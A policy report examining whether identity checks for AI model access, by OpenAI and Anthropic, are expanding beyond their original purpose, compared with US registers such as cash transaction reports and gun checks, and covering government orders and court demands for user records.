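The rule on cash reports is the clearest example of threshold drift among the five systems. In the early 1970s, its $10,000 threshold was more than a typical American household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept pace with prices. With inflation of about 3% a year since then, it would be roughly $80,000 today.

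| Year | Cash reports filed |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 9.0 million |
| 2002 | 12.9 million |
| 2006 | More than 15 million |
| 2023 | 20.9 million |
| 2025 | 21.5 million |

The first and third figures appear in GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) and *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). The growth reflects more than the effect of inflation. Congress and the Treasury also brought more kinds of business under the rule, and software became better at adding up a customer's transactions, while people's switch from cash to cards slowed the growth.

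A better test is to apply a different threshold to the same year's transactions. GAO did this for every year from 2014 to 2023 and found that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%. In 2023 that would have left about two million reports at most, instead of 20.9 million. Even a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65%. So at least nine in ten of the reports cover transactions that inflation brought under the 1972 rule without a vote.

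The fixed $10,000 threshold also led banks to keep more records. A customer who splits a deposit to stay under it may be committing a crime, and the bank must report her as suspicious. Banks filed over 500,000 such reports in 2023 about transactions below the threshold. Because several small transactions in a day can add up to a reportable one, some banks identify the person at the counter for much smaller amounts, and one large bank starts at $500. Separately, in 2013 FinCEN made banks use a longer electronic form, which asks for details such as gender because police had said these would help. GAO's survey found that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender information.

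Investigators used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. GAO cautions that portal data miss some use, since nine federal agencies can download the reports to their own systems. Even so, an estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher reporting threshold would hurt their work. The agencies that search the reports do not pay to prepare them, which helps explain this view. FinCEN's figures imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, and some banks put it at between $10 and $81.

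Congress ordered a review of the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury missed the deadline. In September 2026, Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). That same month, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported a much lower threshold of $1,000 for certain money-services businesses near the border in Texas and New Mexico, so officials lowered the threshold for some businesses before raising it for any others.

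### What separates the narrow systems from the others

Three of the systems have stayed close to their original purpose, and two have spread well beyond it. The table compares them on five features that might explain the difference.

| System | Legal limit on other uses | Records of approved users | Organised resistance | Central database of users | Purpose | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
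| Firearm checks | Ban on a federal register | Destroyed within 24 hours | Strong | No | Narrow | Few, all about guns |
| Pseudoephedrine logs | Drug law and recalls only | At least two years | Weak | Yes, privately run | Narrow | Few |
| Pathogen vetting | Weak | Kept | Weak | Yes | Narrow | Few |
| Prescription monitoring | Varies by state | Kept; period varies | Moderate | One per state | Broad | Many |
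| Bank checks | Weak | Five years or more | Strong, mostly about cost | Yes | Broad | Many |

Keeping records in a central database does not necessarily lead to their use for other purposes. Pseudoephedrine buyers and laboratory workers are listed in central databases, and their records have mostly been used only for the original purpose. Prompt deletion can't be necessary to prevent wider use either, since only the gun system does it. It may still be the most dependable protection where many people want the records, as California's choice not to delete gun records promptly suggests.

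In all five cases, how narrow the system's purpose was fits with whether it spread, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. "Narrow" is a judgement, and it is easier to call a purpose narrow once we know the system didn't spread. Systems with narrow purposes also tend to hold records that few outsiders want. Police, tax officials and immigration officers can all use a person's bank history, but a record of cold medicine purchases is of little use to anyone except drug investigators.

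The best evidence that a statutory ban limits function creep comes from comparing access to bank records and gun-check records after September 2001. Counterterrorism investigators had reason to want both. Congress gave them more access to bank records, but the Justice Department kept the FBI out of the gun-check records. The ban on a gun register gave the department a legal reason to refuse, and gun owners gave Congress a political reason to leave the ban alone. The effects of the law and the politics are hard to separate, because the movement that defends the ban also helped write it.

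A ban works only against the authorities it binds. Oregon's rule requiring a court order applied to the state's own officials, but a federal subpoena overrode it. Similarly, the federal ban on a gun register does not stop California from keeping one.

Organised groups tend to resist changes that hurt their own members, which may not be the changes that hurt the people in the records. Banks fought a duty to collect proof of citizenship because it would have meant a lot of paperwork, but they had much less reason to fight for customers whose details they already held. The makers of cold medicine even paid for the log, because it protected them from something worse.

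Five cases can't show which of five causes matters most. Even if each cause were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and these systems cover at most five of them. All five systems also come from one country, and selection bias affects them as it does the general registers. Comparisons within a case, such as the same gun sale under federal and Californian law, deserve more weight than the tally in the table.

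### Where the AI checks fit

The AI checks look most like pathogen vetting in size and subject. On this evidence, the identity check alone could stay narrow for a long time, even with weak legal protection.

The activity log is much more like a bank history or a prescription record. It shows what a person did over weeks or months, it grows with every use, and investigators can learn things from it that have nothing to do with the original check. The two systems that spread most were the ones that kept a running record like this on many people. If an AI programme attracts new uses, they will probably start with the log.

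The AI checks lack most of the protections in the gun system. They are based on company policies, no statute forbids a register of approved users, and there is no published deadline for deleting ID images. Security researchers are well informed and can complain loudly, but they have far less influence over legislators than the gun lobby. Like the medicine makers, they may also accept a register rather than lose access.

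In one respect, early deletion should be easier for an AI company than for the FBI. The FBI needs a buyer's name to get a gun back, but a company can cut off a user's access to a model's abilities by changing the account's settings. The company might still want some record of the ID, to stop a banned user from signing up again or to help investigate an attack. Those are reasons to keep a limited record of people who broke the rules, but much weaker reasons to keep the passport image of everyone who passed the check.

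## Have the AI identity checks already expanded?

The AI identity checks have expanded since 2025, mostly by reaching more people. OpenAI has extended a check on developers to more models, features and products, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now check businesses as well as individuals. Neither company's published rules show a new use for passport images or face scans. But OpenAI's help page no longer explains why the company checks people, and Anthropic has removed a sentence about deleting people's data from its help page.

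### OpenAI's check on developers

OpenAI introduced this check in April 2025 for organisations that connect their own software to its models. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* quotes the help page of the time, where OpenAI said that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies and that it was adding verification "to mitigate unsafe use of AI". Someone from the organisation had to show a government ID. According to heise online's *AI access only with verification*, the check applied only to upcoming models.

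The same month, developers found that OpenAI also required ID for some features of published models that they could otherwise use without it. In *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer at the highest spending level reported that they could use the new reasoning model o3 but could not stream its answers, meaning receive them as the model wrote them. The help text quoted in the thread also required verification for reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of how a model reached its answer. That rule applied to o3 and o4-mini, and to the older o1 and o3-mini.

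OpenAI then extended the verification requirement to more models. Even customers at the highest spending level had to verify to use its image model, a developer reported in another thread on OpenAI's forum. In replies to *We need to talk about org verification*, developers complained that many GPT-5 models were closed to unverified organisations. A German customer of a chatbot-building service had paid for a year in advance and could use only GPT-4 models. The original poster also complained that OpenAI had stopped mentioning the ID requirement when it announced new models.

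A check that applies only to new models will expand even if nobody changes the rule. Each release puts another model behind the check, while the models outside it grow older and less useful. Because of this threshold drift, people who refuse the check could give up more every year even if OpenAI never extends it to models it has already released.

OpenAI last edited the help page around 19 October 2026. The page is still titled *API Organization Verification*, but OpenAI now says it may require verification for "certain products, features, models, or programs". OpenAI may check a person, a business or both. A business may have to supply a tax number and official documents and undergo "compliance or risk screening". OpenAI has removed the page's statement of purpose, and it does not name a vendor or give a retention period there.

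Advertisers are the most surprising addition, because checking who buys adverts has little to do with preventing unsafe use of AI. But they only have to pass the business check, so OpenAI has not used its new advertising product as a reason to collect more passports. It might well have checked advertisers even if it had never checked developers, since any company that sells advertising has to worry about fraud.

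A smaller change may affect how long OpenAI keeps data. Previously, an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Now an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI does not mention a date after which they can verify another. OpenAI may therefore have to keep the record needed to enforce the limit indefinitely, instead of for 90 days.

Some of the current rules limit the damage. An organisation that fails the check keeps the access it already had, and approval for one product does not automatically unlock another. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes a separate, stricter check, which the company occasionally uses to make sure that people are eligible for its services. OpenAI may ask for a government ID, and it makes no exceptions.

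### Model copying as an unstated purpose

Many developers suspected that the real aim of OpenAI's 2025 identity checks was to stop competitors from copying its models. The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers.

The timing of OpenAI's ID check fits a concern about intellectual property theft. In January 2025, according to IT Brew, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI introduced the check three months later. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists protection against intellectual property theft among OpenAI's likely reasons. It also lists linking real identities to prompts that get past a model's safeguards, which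 is much closer to OpenAI's stated purpose.

The choice of features only partly fits the aim of preventing copying. Reasoning summaries would help someone copy a model, because they reveal something of how it works through a problem. Streaming would help little, because it delivers the same answer as an ordinary request. One developer in the forum thread pointed out that streaming isn't obviously more dangerous either.

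In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists "stronger verification for high-risk accounts" among the countermeasures. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

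OpenAI's limit of one organisation per ID is useful against copying. By Anthropic's figures, the copiers averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each account had needed a different person's ID, they would have had to find about 24,000 people willing to lend theirs, or use fewer accounts and risk attracting attention. The checks still can't stop a determined copier, who could pay people to pass them or use stolen accounts, as the forum poster argued. The limit also helps keep out people OpenAI has already banned, so it doesn't prove which aim OpenAI had.

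Preventing competitors from copying its models was probably one of OpenAI's reasons for the checks from the start, though the evidence is circumstantial. If so, this isn't function creep in Koops's sense, because the function did not change. OpenAI would have told its customers too little about the checks' purpose. OpenAI could reply that copying also breaks its rules, but few people handing over a passport to prevent "unsafe use of AI" would have guessed that they were also protecting OpenAI from competitors.

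### Anthropic's help page from May to August

Anthropic began checking some users' IDs in April 2026 and explained the process on a help page. It had rewritten parts of the page by 30 August:

| Subject | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom Anthropic checks | Individuals | Individuals and businesses |
| Who processes the data | Persona, under Anthropic's instructions | "Fraud prevention partners"; Persona still holds the ID and selfie |
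| What vendors may do with it | Verify people, and improve Persona's ability to prevent fraud | Verify people and prevent fraud |
| Deletion | Persona must delete the data within limits set by Anthropic and the law | No such sentence |
| Reasons for a ban after verification | Breaking the rules, an unsupported location, being under 18 | Breaking the rules is the only example |
| Anthropic's promise | To use the data only to confirm identity | Unchanged |

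The business check is an expansion because an organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, in addition to the applicant's own ID.

The other changes are harder to interpret. The plural "partners" may mean that Anthropic has hired more vendors, or only that its lawyers wanted a phrase that would still apply if it changed vendors. The new wording on fraud might even be narrower than the old one, since Anthropic no longer mentions vendors using the data to improve their own services. But if partners can use one client's data to prevent fraud against another, the new wording allows more than it appears to.

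With the sentence on deletion gone, users in August could no longer point to a public commitment, as they could in May, that Persona would delete their data within set limits. The removal doesn't show that Persona keeps anything for longer. Anthropic still says that it decides how long the data is kept, and its contract with Persona may not have changed.

Similarly, Anthropic can still ban people for being under 18, because its terms require users to be adults. The shorter list only makes such a ban harder for them to anticipate. One change did help users: between May and August, Anthropic dropped its instruction that banned users log in before filling out the appeal form. The page's text was the same in November as in August.

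### The privacy policy of July 2026

A company can rewrite a help page without changing its practices, so the privacy policy is a useful comparison. Anthropic published a new policy on 8 June 2026, a month before it took effect. Anthropic's public change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, lists "Verification Data" among the additions and gives the safety and security of the service as the reason. The new policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform.

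The July policy change mostly described an existing practice. Anthropic had introduced ID checks in April, so for almost three months it could ask consumers for a passport under a privacy policy that had no section on verification. Anyone watching only the policy would have missed the expansion during that time and then wrongly dated it to July.

The policy describes the purposes more broadly than the help page. According to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), they include administering accounts, enforcing the terms of service, resolving security problems, and investigating fraud and criminal conduct. Anthropic could argue that these are reasons for confirming an identity, not further uses of the data. But a user who has read that Anthropic will use her ID "to confirm who you are and not for any other purposes" would hardly expect it to be used in a criminal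 investigation.

PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* raises a problem with consent. Anthropic cites consent as one of its legal grounds for handling biometric data, and the technology lawyer Tanya Chib points out that under European law consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy what happens to a user who refuses. Biometric Update noted that Anthropic also doesn't define the "certain circumstances" in which it will ask for the data.

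When users objected, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic replied on X that the change concerned appeals and affected a "small subset of users". Instead of banning flagged users outright, Anthropic would let them prove their identity. TechCrunch suggested that Anthropic might also be responding to the US government, which had just forced it to withdraw its newest cybersecurity models, but Shihipar denied any link to those models.

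His explanation seems accurate for the help page but doesn't account for the privacy policy. Shihipar dated the update to 17 June, nine days after Anthropic published the policy. A user's comparison on Diffchecker, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows that the only help page rule Anthropic changed in that period was the one on appealing a ban. But throughout that time Anthropic also listed access to "certain capabilities" and "routine platform integrity checks" as occasions for verification, so appeals were one of several uses of the check.

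### From one cyber tier to three

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which covered four models. On 6 October, Anthropic announced on the programme's help page that the programme now had three tiers and included the more capable Mythos models.

Adding tiers does not necessarily make a check more intrusive. A company with one tier has to ask every applicant for enough evidence to justify access for the most dangerous work it allows. With three tiers, it can ask a malware analyst for less than it asks a team that attacks power grids. Anthropic doesn't say in the note what applicants to the old tier had to provide, so it is unclear whether the typical applicant now provides more or less.

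Anthropic has kept the programme fairly narrow in other ways. Approval doesn't carry over to an applicant's other organisations, and developers who just want to review code or fix known flaws don't need it. But applicants now go through a general Verification Portal and choose the cyber programme from a list. Because the portal already exists, each new programme will take Anthropic less work to set up than the first.

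### Scoring the changes

The table scores the changes on the six kinds of expansion. "Possibly" marks a change in wording that would allow an expansion but doesn't prove that one happened. The launch of each check is the starting point, so it does not count as a change.

| Date | Company | Change | Score | How the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Check covers streaming and reasoning summaries | More people | Help page |
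| 2025 | OpenAI | Check covers an image model and GPT-5 models | More people | Error messages; users dispute how openly |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Cyber programme opens to thousands of defenders, with further authentication for higher tiers | More people, more data | Announcement |
| By October 2026 | OpenAI | Business checks, including for advertisers | More people, more data, more uses | Help page |
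| By October 2026 | OpenAI | Limit on reusing an ID no longer ends after 90 days | Possibly longer retention | Help page |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Some flagged users can show ID instead of being banned | More people, lighter consequences | Help page, then a post on X |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Privacy policy describes verification data | No clear change in practice | Announcement |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Business checks | More people, more data | Help page |
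| By August 2026 | Anthropic | "Fraud prevention partners" | Possibly more recipients | Help page |
| By August 2026 | Anthropic | Deletion sentence removed | Possibly longer retention | Help page |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Three cyber tiers | Possibly more data | Dated note |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic | Some enterprises exempt from data retention | Shorter retention | Help page |

Six of the twelve changes brought more people under a check, and three of those six also required more data. Only the check on advertisers clearly added a use. The only evidence for longer retention and more recipients is wording. No change clearly made the consequences of failing a check more severe, and two made the checks milder for at least some users.

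The companies announced three of the changes in a blog post, a change log or a dated note. Most of the others appeared only on a help page. Anthropic logs changes to its privacy policy and links to the old versions, but its page on identity checks has no such log. OpenAI's page shows the date of its last update but not what changed. Users can read the current rules but need an old copy of the page to tell which ones are new.

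OpenAI's check on developers comes closest to function creep as Koops defines it. It began as a way to control access to certain advanced models and is now a general procedure for admitting customers to many kinds of product. OpenAI extended it in small steps and removed the original purpose without explaining why. However, the procedure doesn't use advertisers' passports, so it has spread further than the identity data.

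### Age checks

Age checks reach far more people than capability checks, so counting them together would make the expansion look much larger. They also have a different cause, since many respond to laws that protect children. Anthropic started on age checks before ID checks. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that in December 2025, four months before Anthropic's ID checks began, the company announced that it would flag users who seemed to be under 18.

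OpenAI uses Persona for age checks, as described in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is a minor from signals such as the topics she discusses and the times of day she is active. If it wrongly treats an adult as a teenager, she can correct this by showing Persona a selfie or an ID, or carry on with the teen protections. In some places the law makes verification compulsory, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

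*Callback from Persona ID check does not reach OpenAI*, a forum thread about a technical fault, shows that Persona also handled the check on developers' organisations. The two checks are separate processes, though, and the age check has much better privacy rules. Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days, OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age result, and users may cover their ID number before taking the photograph. OpenAI publishes no such limits for the developer check. It may need to keep a little more data from that check to stop one person from verifying several organisations, but that hardly explains why it doesn't promise a deletion date for the ID image, as it does for the age check.

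SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic uses Yoti, a company that can estimate age from a selfie, for age checks and Persona for identity checks. On phones, Anthropic also relies on age information that some US states require app stores to pass on, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*.

The separation between age checks and identity checks is weaker on paper. The new privacy policy puts both in the same category of data, and the May help page listed being under 18 as a reason for a ban after an identity check. Gizmodo described the Persona check as a form of age verification. If Anthropic merged the two systems, a record that now covers specialists and flagged accounts could include a large share of its users. TechCrunch puts its total users in the tens of millions a month. Neither company's rules show such a merger so far.

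### Proposals to verify more people

Calls for wider checks began as soon as OpenAI introduced its checks. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that verifying organisations was a "baby step". Litan thought that preventing misuse would also require profiling users and software to detect unusual behaviour.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further and proposes access tiers for all AI systems, which regulators would administer instead of developers. Anyone could use basic educational models anonymously. The middle tier, for researchers, developers and businesses, would cover models below the frontier, and users of its more capable models could be required to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models. Toh and Jain argue that as models become more capable, somebody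 identifiable should be accountable for their use. They also warn against using fear of frontier systems to justify restricting systems that pose little risk.

Their rules for assigning tiers could still cover a very wide range of systems. They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record, and the highest of these ratings decides the tier. A system that works for long periods with authority to act in the outside world would move towards the top tier even if its capability were moderate. Many consumer AI products already send messages and change files for their users. If regulators applied the rule strictly, people who now need only an email address to use such a product might have to belong to a vetted organisation.

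*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead proposes verifying buyers of computing power and checking where their chips are after the sale. It aims to make it possible to halt the training of dangerous models, rather than to decide who may use a finished one. Neither proposal is an expansion of the existing checks, but they show that some advocates already regard identity checks as a model for governing AI in general. A legislator who wanted a wider system would not have to design it from scratch.

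### How much twenty months can settle

The record runs from April 2025 to December 2026 for OpenAI, and only from April 2026 for Anthropic's ID checks. It shows that coverage can grow quickly, but it is too short to show whether the identity data will be used only for its original purpose. President Roosevelt ordered other agencies to use the Social Security number seven years after it was introduced, and police gained access to Eurodac twelve years after it opened. TraceTogether's promise failed in less than ten months, so problems can appear early, but a lack of early problems isn't very reassuring.

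The record also doesn't show how much of the expansion was due to having a check already in place and how much to better models. OpenAI put more models behind its check while its models were becoming more capable, and might have done so without an earlier check to build on. Google would make a useful comparison because it vets organisations and leaves them to identify individual users, but it announced its programme only in September 2026.

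Outsiders also don't know how many people each company has checked, or why. Anthropic's spokesperson would not tell TechCrunch how many users were in the "small subset". The help page's wording is consistent with a few thousand users, most of them appealing against a ban, in which case the July policy changed little. It is also consistent with a few million, which would mean that identity checks are already an ordinary condition of using Claude.

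## Can governments and courts turn the records to new uses?

Governments and courts can put the records to uses that neither the company nor its users chose. A court can demand a copy of a record or forbid the company to delete it. A government can also order a company to treat people differently based on their records, without seeing the records itself. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, but Anthropic didn't have the records needed to apply it selectively.

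### The export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received an order at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

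The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required a licence for such access "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

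Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison published the log of a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

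The Commerce Department based the order on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is a "release", since the user never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or source code. It says the government will probably respond by citing the risk of distillation.

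Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

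S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that a letter of this kind does not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application does. As with the Singapore police and TraceTogether, officials used an existing power that was not written with the new system in mind.

### A government list of approved users

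On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies were approved.

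Anthropic had already been choosing which defenders could use its most capable models, but for a few days the government made that choice instead. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day to a small group of partners. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* reports that the government had asked it to limit the release this way. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. On the six-part scale, this counts as a new recipient for a list of approved users, though OpenAI disclosed the sharing and described the arrangement as short-term.

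The controls on both Anthropic models ended on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users globally the next day and mentioned no nationality check. Some websites had reported that the model returned around 18 June with compulsory ID checks. In *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026), Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew its version of that story on 22 June because it could not confirm it.

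### What nationality data would have changed

If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreigners and leaving Americans connected. It would then have used a check introduced to stop misuse to sort people by citizenship. A promise never to share the data would not have prevented this, because Anthropic could have complied without giving the government any user's passport.

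The ID checks that Anthropic already ran could only partly have enforced the order. They covered a minority of users, and an American driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen. A foreign passport doesn't show whether the order applies to its holder either. By the Harvard Law Review's reading, the legal definition behind the order leaves out lawful permanent residents, so a French engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5. To apply the order accurately, Anthropic would have needed proof of immigration status as well as an ID from many people, which is more data than it asks for now.

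But the lack of data also made the shutdown much wider than the order required. American hospitals and software firms lost the models along with everyone else. A company therefore has a commercial reason to collect users' nationality in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $10 million a day from a model, 60% of it from users who could prove that such an order didn't apply to them. An 18-day shutdown for everyone costs $180 million, and one limited to foreign nationals costs $72 million, so having the data would save $108 million. If the company expects a 10% chance of another order each year, the data is worth about $10.8 million a year, minus the cost of collecting and protecting it and the revenue lost from customers who leave because of the collection.

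Companies appear to take the risk seriously. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus of similar government action in future. According to Zhou's summary of the filing in *The China Clause* (2026), new restrictions could last longer or cover more models, and people of certain nationalities may need authorisation even inside the United States. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

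Nothing public shows that Anthropic has begun collecting nationality for this purpose. Anthropic published the privacy policy that introduced "Verification Data" four days before the order, so the policy can't have been a response to it.

The benefit in the example would also go entirely to people the order doesn't cover. Foreign users would lose access in either case, and they might wait longer to get it back. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked for the legal basis of the order, the evidence behind it and the criteria for lifting it, and stressed how much American businesses and public agencies relied on such models. The order's breadth probably helped to end it. With better data, those businesses would have kept their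 access, and fewer people with influence in Washington would have had a reason to complain.

### The ordinary ways to obtain a record

Most government requests are less dramatic and concern one person or a few accounts. American authorities have several ways to obtain stored data:

| Route | Who approves it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often a prosecutor or an agency, without a judge | Account details, such as a name and email address |
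| Court order | A judge | Further records that don't include content |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause | Content, meaning prompts and answers |
| National Security Letter | A senior FBI official, without a judge | Limited information about who a user is |
| Foreign intelligence order or directive | A special court, though not always for each target | Content and other records |
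| Preservation request | The investigator | Keeping data in place until one of the others arrives |

The law makes it easier to find out who somebody is than to read what they wrote. This made some sense when an account's identity was whatever name the user had typed into a form. After an ID check, a subpoena can obtain a legal name that the company has compared with a government document.

It is less clear how easily investigators could get the document itself. Anthropic defines non-content data as a user's name, email address "or other basic account information", but doesn't say whether this includes a passport image or a face template. Investigators could also send a demand to Persona, which holds the images, and that demand might never appear in Anthropic's published figures.

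A preservation request can stop the scheduled deletion of records, but it does not let the investigator see them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic deleted prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 30 days unless it needed them for a safety investigation or a legal obligation. If an investigator sends a request for a user's log on day 29, Anthropic keeps the log for another 90 days while the investigator seeks a warrant.

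Investigators have already tried to identify a person from their prompts. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant of this kind against OpenAI. A suspect had told an undercover agent investigating a child-abuse website that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some harmless prompts. Homeland Security then asked OpenAI for details of whoever had entered those prompts, including names, addresses and payment data. The agents appear to have identified the man from other things he had told them. If he had been a verified user, OpenAI might have been able to name him immediately. Few people would object in that case, but the same method would work on a security researcher whose prompt turned up in someone else's attack.

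### What the companies promise

Anthropic says it won't give users' information to a government "except in accordance with valid legal process", apart from emergencies in which someone may be hurt or killed. It also says it may reject overly broad requests, and that it will tell the user about a request unless it believes the law forbids this or a rare exception applies, such as a child at risk. If the data belongs to a business customer, Anthropic generally asks the authorities to approach the business first, but a freelance bug hunter has no employer to receive the request or pay a lawyer to fight it.

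OpenAI makes similar commitments in a policy that took effect in January 2026. The company requires a warrant for content and accepts a subpoena, court order or warrant for other data. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows more disclosure than its promise does. ConductAtlas, a website that compares versions of companies' terms, reproduces the text in force since July 2026. Anthropic may share personal data with authorities if it has a "good-faith belief" that doing so is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, prevent serious harm to people or property, deal with fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its own terms. Several of these grounds require no subpoena or warrant. The earlier policy was hardly stricter, since it let Anthropic disclose data to regulators to assist in investigations.

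The help page has a narrower rule for verification data, which Anthropic promises to disclose beyond Persona only under valid legal process. Anthropic doesn't explain which text applies if it suspects a verified user of a crime and no authority has yet served it with a demand. A cautious user would assume that the broader text might apply.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

The largest known order to preserve chatbot records came from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to look for cases where ChatGPT had reproduced their work, and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

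Before the order, OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order required it to keep the chats of ordinary ChatGPT users worldwide, including those on paid individual plans, even though they had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It did not affect business customers on the Enterprise plan or developers with zero data retention. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

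The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after interrupting deletion for about four and a half months, under an agreement the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged.

The two sides then fought over which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers wanted all of a 20-million-conversation sample that OpenAI had drawn from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, and Stein agreed in January 2026. A protective order limited who could see the chats and how they could use them.

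Removing names and email addresses was a serious safeguard, and nobody in the case was trying to identify the users. But chats can still contain other details that people write about themselves. A security researcher's chat might mention a client, an unreleased product or an unusual flaw, any of which could identify her to a colleague.

The New York Times order's exemption for zero data retention matters most for identity-gated access. A judge can't order a company to keep a log it never makes, so customers who accept logging in exchange for a stronger model lose the protection that some developers had under that order.

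Private litigants can also request a particular user's data. OpenAI (2026) says on its page about civil requests that it will notify users before disclosing anything "where legally possible and appropriate". A company that suspected a verified researcher of breaking into its systems could sue and request the researcher's data without involving the police.

### How often governments ask

The published numbers are small, but OpenAI's are growing quickly. The table shows OpenAI's figures for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026 (the last from its *Trust & transparency*), along with Anthropic's latest two sets.

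| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
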